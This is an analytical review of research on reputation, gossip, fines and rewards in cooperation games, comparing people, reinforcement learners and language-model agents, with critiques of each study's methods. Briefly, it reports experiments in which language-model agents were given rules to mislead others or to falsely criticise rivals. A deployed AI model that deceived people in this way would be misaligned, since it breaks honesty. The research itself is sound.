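| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

A norm can also depend on the donor's own reputation. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all such norms in the 2000s and found eight, now called the *leading eight*, that sustain nearly full cooperation when mistakes are rare and prevent any rare newcomer strategy from spreading. In all eight, a donor gets a good reputation by helping a good recipient and a bad one by refusing to, so a bad donor can recover by helping somebody good. A good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient remains good.

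The leading eight norms differ in how they label three kinds of donor: a good donor who gives to a bad recipient, a bad donor who gives to a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient. Each can be labelled good or bad, which makes eight norms. Simple standing and stern judging are among them. Image scoring and shunning are not, because they label a good donor bad for refusing a bad recipient.

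In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, agents that began by always defecting could learn the strategy that goes with each of the eight norms. When agents can almost always see one another's reputations, these strategies are stable if the discount factor is above *c*/*b*, which is also the threshold for tit-for-tat.

### Language models as judges

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 language models to judge people who had helped or refused to help somebody. Their 43,200 prompts varied the recipient's reputation, the names and the situation. Nearly all the models approved of helping people with good reputations and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping people with bad reputations, but the models disagreed with each other about refusing them. Judgments tended to shift from image scoring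 towards simple standing in newer and larger models, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who copied successful strategies under each norm, with a benefit five times the cost. Cooperation averaged about 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Image scoring can evidently support a fair amount of cooperation without being stable.

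These figures apply when everyone agrees about everyone's reputation. When people held private opinions, a norm close to stern judging produced almost no cooperation, while norms close to image scoring sustained more. Suppose Ann thinks Dan is bad, Bob thinks he is good, and Ann refuses to help Dan. Under stern judging, Ann thinks her refusal was right and Bob thinks it was wrong, so they now disagree about Ann's reputation too. Under image scoring, they only need to agree on what Ann did to agree about her reputation.

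When Pires and colleagues told four of the models to judge so as to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. This shift would have produced less cooperation than simple standing in the simulations with public reputations.

We can't infer from a model's judgements how it would treat anyone. Jung and colleagues tested how models treat partners in single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each partner had a public score based on how often it had cooperated. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more. Telling the models that future opponents would see their choice raised cooperation by 12 points in reasoning models and 4 points in instruction-tuned models. When choices were private, reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the top score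 of 5 than against those with a score of 4, perhaps because very trustworthy partners are tempting to exploit. The scores used image scoring, which ignores the reputations of the players a partner defected against, so the test couldn't show whether a model would excuse a partner that had defected only against players with bad reputations.

### Gossip among agents that never meet twice

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, let language-model agents create reputations by talking about one another. Nine agents played a donation game in which the donor could give up 1 point so that the recipient gained 5. Each of the 36 possible pairs met once, one pair per round, and every agent was donor four times and recipient four times. An agent would finish with 16 points if everyone always gave, and with nothing if nobody did.

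This matching rule removes direct reciprocity, because a recipient can't later reward or punish its donor. If nobody else finds out what the donor did, the donor loses 1 point by giving and gets nothing back, so a selfish donor should refuse no matter how much it values the future. However, a disappointed recipient might refuse its own next partner, and a chain of refusals could eventually reach the original donor. Zhu and colleagues' proof assumes that this doesn't happen.

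In the gossip condition, each recipient sent a public message about its donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors could read these messages and refuse to give to agents with a bad record. Giving can then be in a donor's interest if the game has no known end and the discount factor is at least *c*/*b*, which is 0.2 here. In the agents' prompt, the discount factor was 0.99. If the agents know which round is the last, cooperation unravels backward from that round, as it does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

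Here is how often the agents gave, with the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models in the last four rows:

| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0% | 100% | 0% |
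| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Gossip increased giving in every model when the game had no known end. The reasoning models seem to have responded to the incentive, not just to the gossip prompts' warning that the recipient will publish a permanent message about the donor. They saw the same warning when the game had a known end, and they almost never gave (last column). GPT-4o Mini gave 96% of the time even with a known end, so incentives don't explain its generosity.

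Each figure averages only five runs, and the standard errors for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen in the middle column are between 16 and 24 points, so the ranking of the models means little. Llama's 94% fell to 17% when both partners chose at the same time. Nine agents run out of new partners after 36 rounds under this matching rule, so a game without an end isn't really possible. The result therefore depends on the agents believing that the game would continue.

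Zhu and colleagues tested whether the agents paid attention to reputations by adding a probe partner that always refused to give and never gossiped. The others gave to it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. This is good evidence of indirect reciprocity, because the others' refusals affected only the agent that had earned them.

This test was easier, though, because the probe never reported the donors that refused to help it, so they could punish it without risking their own reputations. The test therefore avoided the problem that undermines image scoring. A harder test used two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two.

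### One contribution and several reputations

Suppose Ann shares a pool with Bob, who has a good reputation, and Dan, who has a bad one. She can't help Bob without also helping Dan, so an observer has to judge a single act that treats both alike. Under stern judging, for example, contributing is good because it helps Bob but bad because it helps Dan. Researchers extending indirect reciprocity to groups have to resolve such conflicts. *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (2025) does this by giving the group a single reputation.

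Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, instead let players respond to the mixture of reputations in their group. In their model, three strangers from a very large population play one public goods game, in which each contributes 1 or nothing. An observer then labels each player, and new groups form. Both a player's choice and the observer's judgement of it can depend on the player's current label and on how many of their co-players are labelled good.

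There are six such situations, since a player is good or bad and has two, one or no good co-players. A strategy specifies an act for each situation, and a norm specifies a judgement of each of the two possible acts in each situation. Together they have 18 yes-or-no entries, which gives 262,144 combinations of norm and strategy. Wei and colleagues checked them all. They assumed a 2% rate for each of three errors: failing to contribute by accident, wrongly receiving a good label and wrongly receiving a bad one.

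With a multiplier *r* of 2, Wei and colleagues found 656 combinations in which a cooperative strategy was evolutionarily stable. The number fell to 250 at *r* = 1.5 and 128 at *r* = 1.1. These 128 also kept payoffs above 90% of the level under full cooperation, and they all follow a rule the researchers call "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute if both co-players are good. A good player withholds if exactly one co-player is bad, and keeps their good reputation. These requirements fix five of the norm's twelve judgements. The other seven can each be either good or bad, which gives 2⁷ = 128 norms, each with one stable cooperative strategy. In groups of four, the same rule produced 2,048 combinations.

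The rule is necessary for keeping cooperation close to its maximum and for protecting it when the pool returns very little. Wei and colleagues go too far in describing it as both necessary and sufficient for cooperation, since 528 other combinations were also stable at *r* = 2, although with less cooperation.

### Why one bad member is enough

When everyone contributes, each player earns *r* − 1. If Dan never contributes and his two co-players always do, he earns 2*r*/3, which is more at any *r* below 3. His co-players therefore have to withhold often enough to make free-riding unprofitable. If they contribute with probability *q* when Dan is in their group, and we ignore errors, he does worse than they normally do only if

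$$q < \frac{3(r-1)}{2r}$$

At *r* = 2 the limit is 0.75, so even fairly lenient players can keep Dan from prospering. At *r* = 1.1 it is 0.14, and only players who nearly always withhold can stop him. This helps explain why so few combinations survive at low multipliers.

When free-riders are rare, good players can stop one like Dan only by withholding when he is the single bad member of the group. If 1% of the population are free-riders, Ann will have one as a co-player in about 2% of her groups and two in only 0.01%. A natural extension of the pairwise norms would have good players withhold only when *all* of their co-players are bad, but Dan would then nearly always be grouped with two good players who contribute. Groups with two bad co-players are so rare that what a good player does in them hardly matters, which is why the rule leaves it open.

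The rule is hard on good players who happen to be in the same group as a bad one. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are all contributors and *r* is 2, but an observer has wrongly labelled Bob bad. Ann and Carol withhold. Bob contributes, because both his co-players are good and contributing will restore his name. The last column shows the equivalent donation games, in which Ann and Carol can refuse Bob and still give to each other:

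| | Nobody has a bad name | Bob has a bad name, pool | Bob has a bad name, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Carol, each | 1 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Bob | 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Group total | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Bob does equally badly in both games. But in the public goods game, Ann and Carol also withhold from each other, although both have good reputations, and the group loses twice as much as in the pairwise game.

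The damage lasts only one round because the groups then change, whereas a single lapse ended cooperation permanently under the strict rule for repeated games. Larger groups would stop cooperating more often because they are more likely to include a bad player, but Wei and colleagues examined only groups of three and four.

### A tipping point

In the pairwise model, the share of players with good names always settles at the same level, no matter where it starts. Glynatsi and colleagues show that this share follows a quadratic equation. Because observers occasionally assign the wrong label, the share rises when nobody is good and falls when everybody is. A quadratic with these properties has only one resting point between the two extremes. With three players, the equation is cubic and can have three resting points. The highest and lowest are stable, and the middle one is a tipping point above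 which populations move toward cooperation and below which they move toward defection.

Wei and colleagues found a tipping point in 12 of their 128 combinations. In these, a player with a bad reputation struggles to regain a good one when few others have good reputations. Under the strictest norms, the player can regain it only by contributing in a group with two co-players who have good reputations.

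Suppose only 100 of 10,000 players have good reputations, and observers wrongly assign a bad reputation 5% of the time and a good one 0.01% of the time, as in Wei and colleagues' model. About five good players lose their reputations each round. In the group game, a bad player needs two good co-players to recover and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting them. About one player recovers this way each round and another through an observer's mistake, so the number of good players falls. In a donation game, a bad donor needs only one good recipient and has a 1 in 100 chance of meeting one. About 94 players then recover each round, so the number of good players rises.

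Under one of these strict norms, the tipping point is about 5% good players, assuming that nobody fails to contribute by accident and that good players keep their good reputation whatever group they are in. A population that starts above this level ends up with 94% good players, while one that starts below it ends up with about 0.2%. Cooperation is therefore fairly stable until nearly everyone has lost their good reputation, after which it is very hard to restore. Reducing errors to the level at which cooperation used to survive won't bring it back, an effect known as hysteresis.

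The tipping point also depends on very lopsided errors. In the case Wei and colleagues examined most closely, it disappeared when mistaken "bad" labels were no more than about 20 times as common as mistaken "good" ones, whereas in the example above they are 500 times as common. The danger comes from combining unforgiving norms with observers who are much too quick to condemn, so most groups that follow the halting rule needn't face it.

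### Do language models follow the halting rule?

Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge both acts in all six situations, 50 times each. They called the acts X and Y to avoid loaded words such as "defect". Given only the basic facts, both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, whatever the reputations involved. This pattern is close to image scoring.

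Two other prompts gave the models more guidance, one by summarising the features shared by the leading eight and the other by explaining that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free-riding. Both made the models more willing to approve of withholding, especially when both co-players were bad. When only one was bad, the models approved less than half the time. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving to protect cooperation from free-riders.

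The models may instead have judged it unfair to punish the good co-player. Withholding from two bad players harms no good player, whereas withholding from one good and one bad player punishes both. A judge who thinks it's fair to refuse Dan but unfair to refuse Bob would give the same pattern of answers as one who is reluctant to punish anybody. A researcher could tell these judges apart by asking the same models about refusing Dan in a donation game, where Bob isn't affected.

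### What a reputation effect in a group reveals

If agents contribute less when a group includes somebody with a bad name, they are using information about reputations, but this doesn't show that they would treat that person worse than the others. Suppose Ann gives a weight of 0.4 to the payoffs of good people and 0 to those of bad people, and considers only the current round. With three players and *r* = 2, she contributes if her weights for the other two add up to more than 0.5. She therefore contributes with two good players but withholds with Bob, who is good, and Dan, who is bad. In the equivalent donation games, she gives to anyone whose weight is above 0.25, so she would help Bob and refuse Dan. This difference isn't visible in the public goods game because withholding affects Bob and Dan equally.

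Ann might also withhold for reasons other than a grudge against Dan. If she is a conditional cooperator, she may withhold because his record leads her to expect a smaller total contribution. If she is selfish and the norm excuses withholding from a mixed group, Dan's presence lets her save a third of a token and keep her good reputation. Making her choice private would help identify selfishness, because a selfish Ann would then also withhold from two good players.

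The same doubt applies to comparisons between identifiable and anonymous groups, such as those in the video-game-like world Clean Up. Members who contribute more when others can identify them may care about their own reputations without caring about anyone else's.

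## Rewards and punishments added to a public goods game

A player in a public goods game can't single out another member through the shared pool, but experimenters can add a second stage that makes this possible. Everyone first contributes as usual and then sees what each member gave. In the second stage, each player can pay to fine or reward any other member.

Suppose a player can spend one token to fine another player three. In the running example, Dan gains 12 tokens by keeping his 20, so a fine of more than 12 makes free-riding unprofitable, and the others need to spend only a little over 4 tokens between them to impose it. If Dan expects the fine, he contributes and nobody has to pay for it. A reward of more than 12 would give him the same incentive, but the others would have to pay it every round he contributes.

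### Fines and rewards among people

Fehr and Gächter's experiments supported the use of fines. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* takes its human benchmark from a later study of theirs and from one by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter. In that benchmark, people contributed an average of 3.0 tokens out of 20 in the final round without fines and 15.2 with them.

Rewards looked less promising at first. In 2007 Martin Sefton, Robert Shupp and James Walker compared rewards with fines in groups whose members' identifying labels changed every round, and people gave fewer rewards as the game went on. Rand and colleagues suspected that the changing labels caused this decline. If Ann can't recognise Dan in the next round, he has no reason to return her reward, and she can't continue a friendly exchange with him.

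They therefore kept the same four people together for 50 rounds with fixed labels, and didn't tell them how long the game would last. The contribution stage was the same as Ann's game. The 192 participants formed 48 groups:

| Second stage | Groups | Contributions from round 1 to round 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | Fell |
| Fines only | 10 | No significant change |
| Rewards only | 11 | Rose |
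| Fines and rewards | 11 | Rose |

Over time people used rewards more and fines less. In the second half of the session, groups with any of the three kinds of second stage earned a larger share of their maximum possible earnings than groups in the plain game, and the three kinds didn't differ significantly from one another. With ten or eleven groups for each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it's safer to say that rewards worked about as well as fines than that they worked equally well.

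Groups with rewards also earned more tokens in total. Rand and colleagues acknowledge that this results partly from the design, because rewards created income that the other groups could not earn. The higher total is still a practical advantage, since a fine leaves both the punisher and the person punished poorer, but it isn't evidence that rewards sustain the public good better.

To compare rewards with fines, Rand and colleagues rely on the eleven groups that could use both. Groups that were more likely to reward members who gave at least the average also contributed more, by about 2 tokens for each 10-percentage-point increase in that likelihood. Groups that were more likely to fine below-average contributors didn't contribute significantly more. But the groups chose how often to reward and fine, so generosity might explain both the rewards and the higher contributions. The comparison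 also misses the effect of fines that were expected but never imposed. If Dan contributes because he expects Ann to fine him otherwise, the data contain a high contribution and no fine.

Rand and colleagues conclude that being able to act on particular people sustains contributions, even when players can't punish. Jacobson and Petrie found that contributions rose without any fines, which fits this explanation. However, the groups in the plain game lacked more than targeting, since they had no way to change anyone's earnings after seeing the contributions. A better comparison would let players pay to fine or reward all the others equally. If contributions fell in that version but not in the targeted one, we could be much more confident that targeting sustains them.

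### Who pays to punish?

Fines create a second free-rider problem. If Ann pays to fine Dan and he starts contributing, Bob and Carol benefit as much as she does without paying anything. Each of the three would rather leave the fine to somebody else, and if they all do, Dan keeps his tokens. Economists call this *second-order free-riding*. Fining the people who don't fine leads to the same problem, because somebody has to pay for those fines too.

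The problem is milder in a small group that stays together than this makes it sound. Suppose that one fine, just large enough to cancel what Dan gains by free-riding, persuades him to contribute from then on. With the multiplier fixed at 1.6, a member who pays for the whole fine recovers the cost after the number of rounds in the last column:

| Group size | Cost of the fine | What the member gains each round if Dan contributes | Rounds needed |
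|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 0.32 | 21 |

In the group of four, even a selfish Ann should fine Dan if she's sure that nobody else will. She would do better if Bob paid to fine him instead, so the players may waste a few rounds waiting for one another, but they don't need altruism to solve the problem. They probably do need it in a group of a hundred. The same is true if the groups change every round, because then Ann pays for the fine and strangers get the benefit.

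People also fine free-riders when nobody can reward them for it. In the experiment by Rand and colleagues, players didn't know what happened between the other members in the second stage, so they couldn't thank someone for fining a free-rider or resent someone for leaving it to others. Some players still paid to fine free-riders, though less often as the session went on. So groups of four can do without a further layer of incentives for fining, although we can't tell from the experiment whether the people who paid were angry at free-riders or trying to raise future contributions.

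### Fines against contributors

A second stage also lets free-riders fine contributors, which researchers call *antisocial punishment*. If Dan spends 4 tokens to fine Ann 12 whenever she contributes, contributing costs her 24 tokens instead of 12. Fines can therefore discourage contributions as well as sustain them.

How often this happens varies widely between countries. Rand and colleagues cite earlier work that found it was rare among participants from the United States and Britain and quite common in Greece and Oman. One explanation is revenge, since a free-rider who has just been fined can guess that a high contributor imposed the fine. Many experiments hide who imposed each fine, which protects the people who punish but may also lead free-riders to take revenge on the wrong person.

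One reply is that the gains from fines exceed their cost in the long run, because groups eventually need few of them. Rand and colleagues accept this for long games among Americans or Britons, but think it almost certainly fails where antisocial punishment is common. Their groups played at Harvard, so their finding that fines sustained contributions comes from a setting favourable to fines.

Rewards avoid this danger, but if a reward is worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver, two free-riders can profit by rewarding each other every round while contributing nothing. Rewards therefore support the public good only if people base them on contributions, as the more successful groups at Harvard tended to do.

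### Clean Up, where learning agents can fine one another

For years, reinforcement learners have been able to fine other players in Clean Up, a game in which five players share an orchard and a river. Players score by collecting apples. Pollution builds up in the river and slows the growth of new apples, so somebody has to leave the orchard to clean the river. Cleaning is the contribution to the public good, and it takes time that the player could have spent collecting apples.

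*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compared people with trained agents in this world. The 120 people played in 24 groups. Each group played seven two-minute episodes in which every player had a distinct colour and a display showed how much each had cleaned, and seven in which the other players looked alike and people saw only their own record. Half the groups started with the identifiable version and half with the anonymous one. The researchers also trained 120 agents for each version.

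| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning, per group | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Group score | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn-taking score, from 0 to 1 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Episodes were twice as long for people as for agents, and the apples grew at different rates, so only the comparisons between versions are meaningful. People cleaned about 17% more when others could identify them, and agents cleaned 41% more. Both groups also took turns at the river more often, instead of dividing it into territories.

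*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same human experiment as the earlier paper. Both describe 120 participants, 50 men and 70 women, with the same average age. The test statistics are also identical, and the 2025 paper reprints the earlier figures. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence about people.

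McKee and colleagues present turn-taking as a prediction of their model, which they then checked against the human data. Hughes and colleagues instead treat the effect of anonymity as a fact about people that a good model should reproduce, and say that other models might reproduce it too. This second claim is easier to defend. But they greatly overstate the effect when they write that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation in Clean Up, since anonymous groups did 85% as much cleaning as identifiable ones and earned 80% as much.

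Some of the cleaning may not have been cooperative. When the other four players did little cleaning, a player who did a lot collected 150 apples on average, compared with 110 for players in groups where all five did little. So a selfish player might clean if nobody else would, but would be tempted to free-ride once the others were cleaning. A player who left the cleaning to the other four collected 466 apples, while players in groups where all five cleaned collected 372 each.

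The researchers built a concern for reputation into the agents' rewards. An agent lost reward when it had recently cleaned less than the group average, and about a fifteenth as much when it had cleaned more than average by the same amount. It saw everyone's record accurately in the identifiable version and had poorer information in the anonymous version. The papers differ on the details, as McKee and colleagues describe a limit on how far the agent could see, while Hughes and colleagues describe added noise. The results are good evidence that this motive can produce turn-taking that nobody programmed, but they can't show whether selfish learners would come to care about their reputations. Because the motive depends only on the average, it gives an agent no reason to treat a hard-working neighbour better than a lazy one.

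Data on who fined whom would have been better evidence of that, but neither paper reports it. People gave up 4 points to fine another player 40, while agents gave up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Hughes and colleagues say they didn't vary the fines because the reputation motive they were studying works without them.

The human participants may have cleaned more when they were identifiable to avoid fines, rather than to earn a good reputation. Making people identifiable lets them earn a good reputation, but it also lets the others find the person who never cleans and take 40 points from them. Participants reported more concern about what others thought of their cleaning in the identifiable version (4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 1.8 in the anonymous one), but people worried about fines could give the same answer. Repeating the experiment without the fining tool would help separate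 the two explanations.

### Language models that choose whether to allow fines

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models decide whether to have a second stage. The paper adapts a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, in which people at first preferred a group without sanctions but increasingly moved to one with them.

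Seven agents played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined a group with sanctions or one without, and contributed up to 20 tokens to its pool. The game multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it among the group's members. Each member of the sanctioning group then had another 20 tokens to keep or spend, with each token buying either a fine of 3 or a reward of 1.

In this table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer, and the last five rows are models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues class as reasoning models:

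| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Fines per reward | Free-riding | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 39.8 |
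| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 37.0 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can lead models to make choices that make sense individually but harm the group, and some of the agents' explanations support this. For example, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff in a group without sanctions.

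The claim in the paper's subtitle, that reasoning models become free-riders, goes further than the data. At low and medium effort, o3-mini hardly ever free-rode and mostly contributed a fixed amount, around half its tokens, whatever happened. It was the only model tested at several levels of reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose with effort, although free-riding was also highest at high effort. These results don't support a general rule that more reasoning means less cooperation. The models compared across classes also differ in many other ways. The high-effort and o1-preview figures each come from a single run, compared with five for the rest, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

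We can't tell from the table whether sanctions raised contributions, because agents chose whether to join the sanctioning group, and those already inclined to contribute may have been more willing to join. At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini always joined but contributed only 11 tokens.

The reported average earnings of 39.8 tokens make sense only if agents in both groups received the extra 20 tokens, but the paper describes these as going only to members of the sanctioning group. If only that group had received them, average earnings couldn't have exceeded 29 tokens, given o1-mini's low contributions and its 28% rate of joining. Joining would also have been worth 20 tokens even to an agent with no interest in fines or rewards. If both groups received the extra tokens, the preference for sanctions wasn't simply a preference for those tokens.

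### Why the models preferred rewards

Every model gave more rewards than fines, whereas the people in the 2006 experiment did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that the models may not understand deterrence. That's possible, but the prices and the models' behaviour suggest simpler explanations.

A reward in this game moves a token from one agent to another, so it doesn't change the group's total. If Ann and Bob reward each other equally, they both end up where they started. A fine costs one agent 1 token and another 3, so the group loses 4. The models that never free-rode had little to punish in one another. When everyone contributes a fair amount, the game doesn't test whether the agents understand deterrence.

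Fines substantially reduced earnings in some groups. If both groups received the extra 20 tokens, agents would earn an average of 40 tokens plus 0.6 times their average contribution, minus what they lost through fines. GPT-4o-mini should have earned about 49 tokens a round without fines but earned only 41, less than o1-preview despite contributing much more. At high effort, o3-mini earned 37 tokens, less than the 40 it would have earned if everyone had contributed nothing and fined no one. Ranking these groups by contributions would give a very different order from ranking them by earnings.

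The agents' labels also changed every round, so an agent could reward another for its contribution in that round but couldn't recognise an agent that had rewarded or fined it before. We can therefore learn about the models' attitudes to contributors and free-riders in general from this experiment, but not whether they repay individuals.

### When fines don't raise contributions

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* offers a more direct test, because its agents played either with a punishment stage or without one. This single-author working draft from June 2026 used Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in Ann's game, with four agents and ten rounds. An agent could again spend one token to fine another agent three. The targeting column below shows how much the punishment an agent received changed with each extra token it had contributed, so a positive number means that agents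 who contributed more were punished more.

| Players | Final contribution without fines | Final contribution with fines | Targeting, all rounds | Targeting, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | – | – |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
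| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The models contributed slightly less with fines at every size, whereas people's contributions rose by 12 tokens. The models had some room to improve, but less than people did, because without fines they were still contributing 8 to 16 tokens in the last round, when people were down to 3.

The small drop in contributions is less certain than the absence of a rise. These figures come from a prompt that called the fines "deductions". When the prompt called them "fees", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.0 tokens, slightly more than with no fines. No wording was consistently best or worst across the models.

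Models at three of the six sizes clearly punished high contributors more heavily than low contributors. The draft argues that this can't be revenge, because the pattern was already present in round 1, before anyone had paid a fine. The argument works for the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, but not for the 7-billion-parameter model, which punished low contributors in the first round and high contributors over the whole game. The largest model punished low contributors throughout, as most people do in the United States and Britain, but its contributions still didn't rise.

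The draft also concludes from the weak link between punishment received and punishment dealt that the agents didn't retaliate. But the printed prompts gave them very little chance to. The prompt for the punishment stage lists the current round's contributions and the price of a fine, but no history, so an agent choosing whom to fine had no record of having been fined. The prompt also told agents that their targets would never learn who was responsible, so even an agent that remembered a fine wouldn't have known whom to fine in return.

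A similar doubt affects the contributions, because none of the printed prompts for the contribution stage mentions fines. If the games with fines used those prompts unchanged, agents could learn about the fines only by noticing that they had earned less than the rules implied. People in the laboratory know about the fines before they contribute. The study suggests that fines don't automatically work on small models as they do on people, but it's weak evidence that these models would ignore a threat they knew about. A program also recorded a fine of zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer, so the agents may have punished more than the results suggest.

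In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave three language model agents written rules to contribute generously and punish free-riders. Three others started with rules to contribute little and mislead the rest. Over 30 generations, a language model revised each side's rules in turn to improve that side's score. The free-riders' score rose from 0.18 to 0.78, about the same as the cooperators' final score. Kumar and colleagues explain that the free-riders had to learn to contribute enough to avoid punishment.

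This is plausible, but they ran no version without fines, so the shared pool alone might have pushed the rules in the same direction. The score also combines use of the pool with a penalty for free-riding, and adds 0.3 for survival in a game where no agent can die, so it isn't a contribution rate.

### What a fine or reward reveals

A contribution depends on the sum of Ann's weights for the other players, whereas a fine or reward tells us about her weight for one of them. If she considers only the current round, she pays 1 token to take 3 from Dan when three times her weight for him is below −1. The thresholds depend on the prices, which vary widely between experiments:

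| Action | Ann chooses it if her weight for the target is |
|---|---|
| Pay 1 to fine 3 | Below −0.33 |
| Pay 4 to fine 40 (people in Clean Up) | Below −0.10 |
| Pay 1 to fine 50 (agents in Clean Up) | Below −0.02 |
| Pay 1 to give 3 | Above 0.33 |
| Pay 1 to give 1 (*Corrupted by Reasoning*) | Above 1 |

A trained agent in Clean Up needs only the slightest dislike of another to fine it, so a fine there would be weak evidence of strong hostility. By contrast, an agent that buys one-for-one rewards acts as if it values the recipient's tokens more than its own. Few people would call the models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that selfless. They may have bought rewards because they expected them to keep contributions high, or because they treated the extra 20 tokens as a budget they were supposed to spend.

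These thresholds fail if Ann fines Dan only to make him contribute in later rounds. An experimenter can remove this motive by announcing the last round in advance and looking only at the fines and rewards players give at the end of that round.

The second stage also makes contributions harder to interpret. If Dan contributes in a single round of the plain game, he must care about the others or misunderstand the rules. Once Ann can fine him, he will contribute even if he is completely selfish, provided he expects to be fined more than 12 tokens for not contributing. So the experimenter learns more about the players who give fines and rewards, but less about those who contribute.

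The two stages influence each other because they share one history. If Ann fines Dan in round 10, she may be punishing him for free-riding in that round or retaliating for a fine in round 9. If Dan both free-rides and fines people, either motive would lead her to fine him. Rand and colleagues note that they can't tell whether people rewarded and punished one another more or less than they would have without a public good, because that would require separate pairwise games for comparison.

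A probe partner could separate some of these motives in the two-stage game if players keep their labels and learn who fined them. Suppose the experimenter scripts Dan to contribute all 20 tokens and then fine Ann 8. His contribution is worth 8 tokens to each of the others, so Ann ends up as well off as if he had done nothing, while Bob and Carol each gain 8 tokens. If Ann rewards Dan, she is responding to what he did for the group. If she fines him, she probably cares more about how he treated her than about his contribution.

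## Helping, attacking and choosing a partner

Agents can help, rob or avoid one another even without a shared pool. Each act has a clear target, and with no contributions to judge, players have one less reason to reward or punish somebody. The motive can still be unclear. Ann may help Dan because he helped her, because she wants his help later, or because she helps everybody.

### Acts that look alike

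Suppose Ann can pay 4 tokens to give Dan 8. Her help is repayment if she gives because he helped her before, and investment if she gives because she expects something back. It is unconditional if she would give in any case. Two changes to the experiment separate these motives:

| Why Ann helps Dan | Dan refused her last time but can return the favour | Dan helped her last time but can't return the favour |
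|---|---|---|
| Repayment | She stops | She continues |
| Investment | She continues if she still expects a return | She stops |
| Unconditional | She continues | She continues |

Changing only Dan's past conduct may not show whether Ann is repaying him or investing in future help. If he refused last time, an investor may expect him to refuse again and stop giving, just as somebody who repays would. The experimenter also needs a situation in which neither Dan nor anyone else can reward Ann, such as a private final round. A language model can be told that a round is the last, but a reinforcement learner must have trained on rounds it could identify as final, or it may keep giving out of habit.

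An attack is retaliation if Ann is responding to harm, predation if she attacks for profit, and spite if she would pay to hurt somebody who has done nothing to her. Here the experimenter has to vary what Dan did and what Ann gains:

| Why Ann attacks Dan | Attack pays, Dan is innocent | Attack costs her, Dan harmed her | Attack costs her, Dan is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | No attack | Attack | No attack |
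| Predation | Attack | No attack | No attack |
| Spite | Attack | Attack | Attack |

Ann's gain includes indirect benefits, such as the extra apples that attackers could collect in Gathering. An attack can also benefit Ann later if it deters Dan from robbing her, so a final round, with no later rounds to influence, is useful for studying attacks too.

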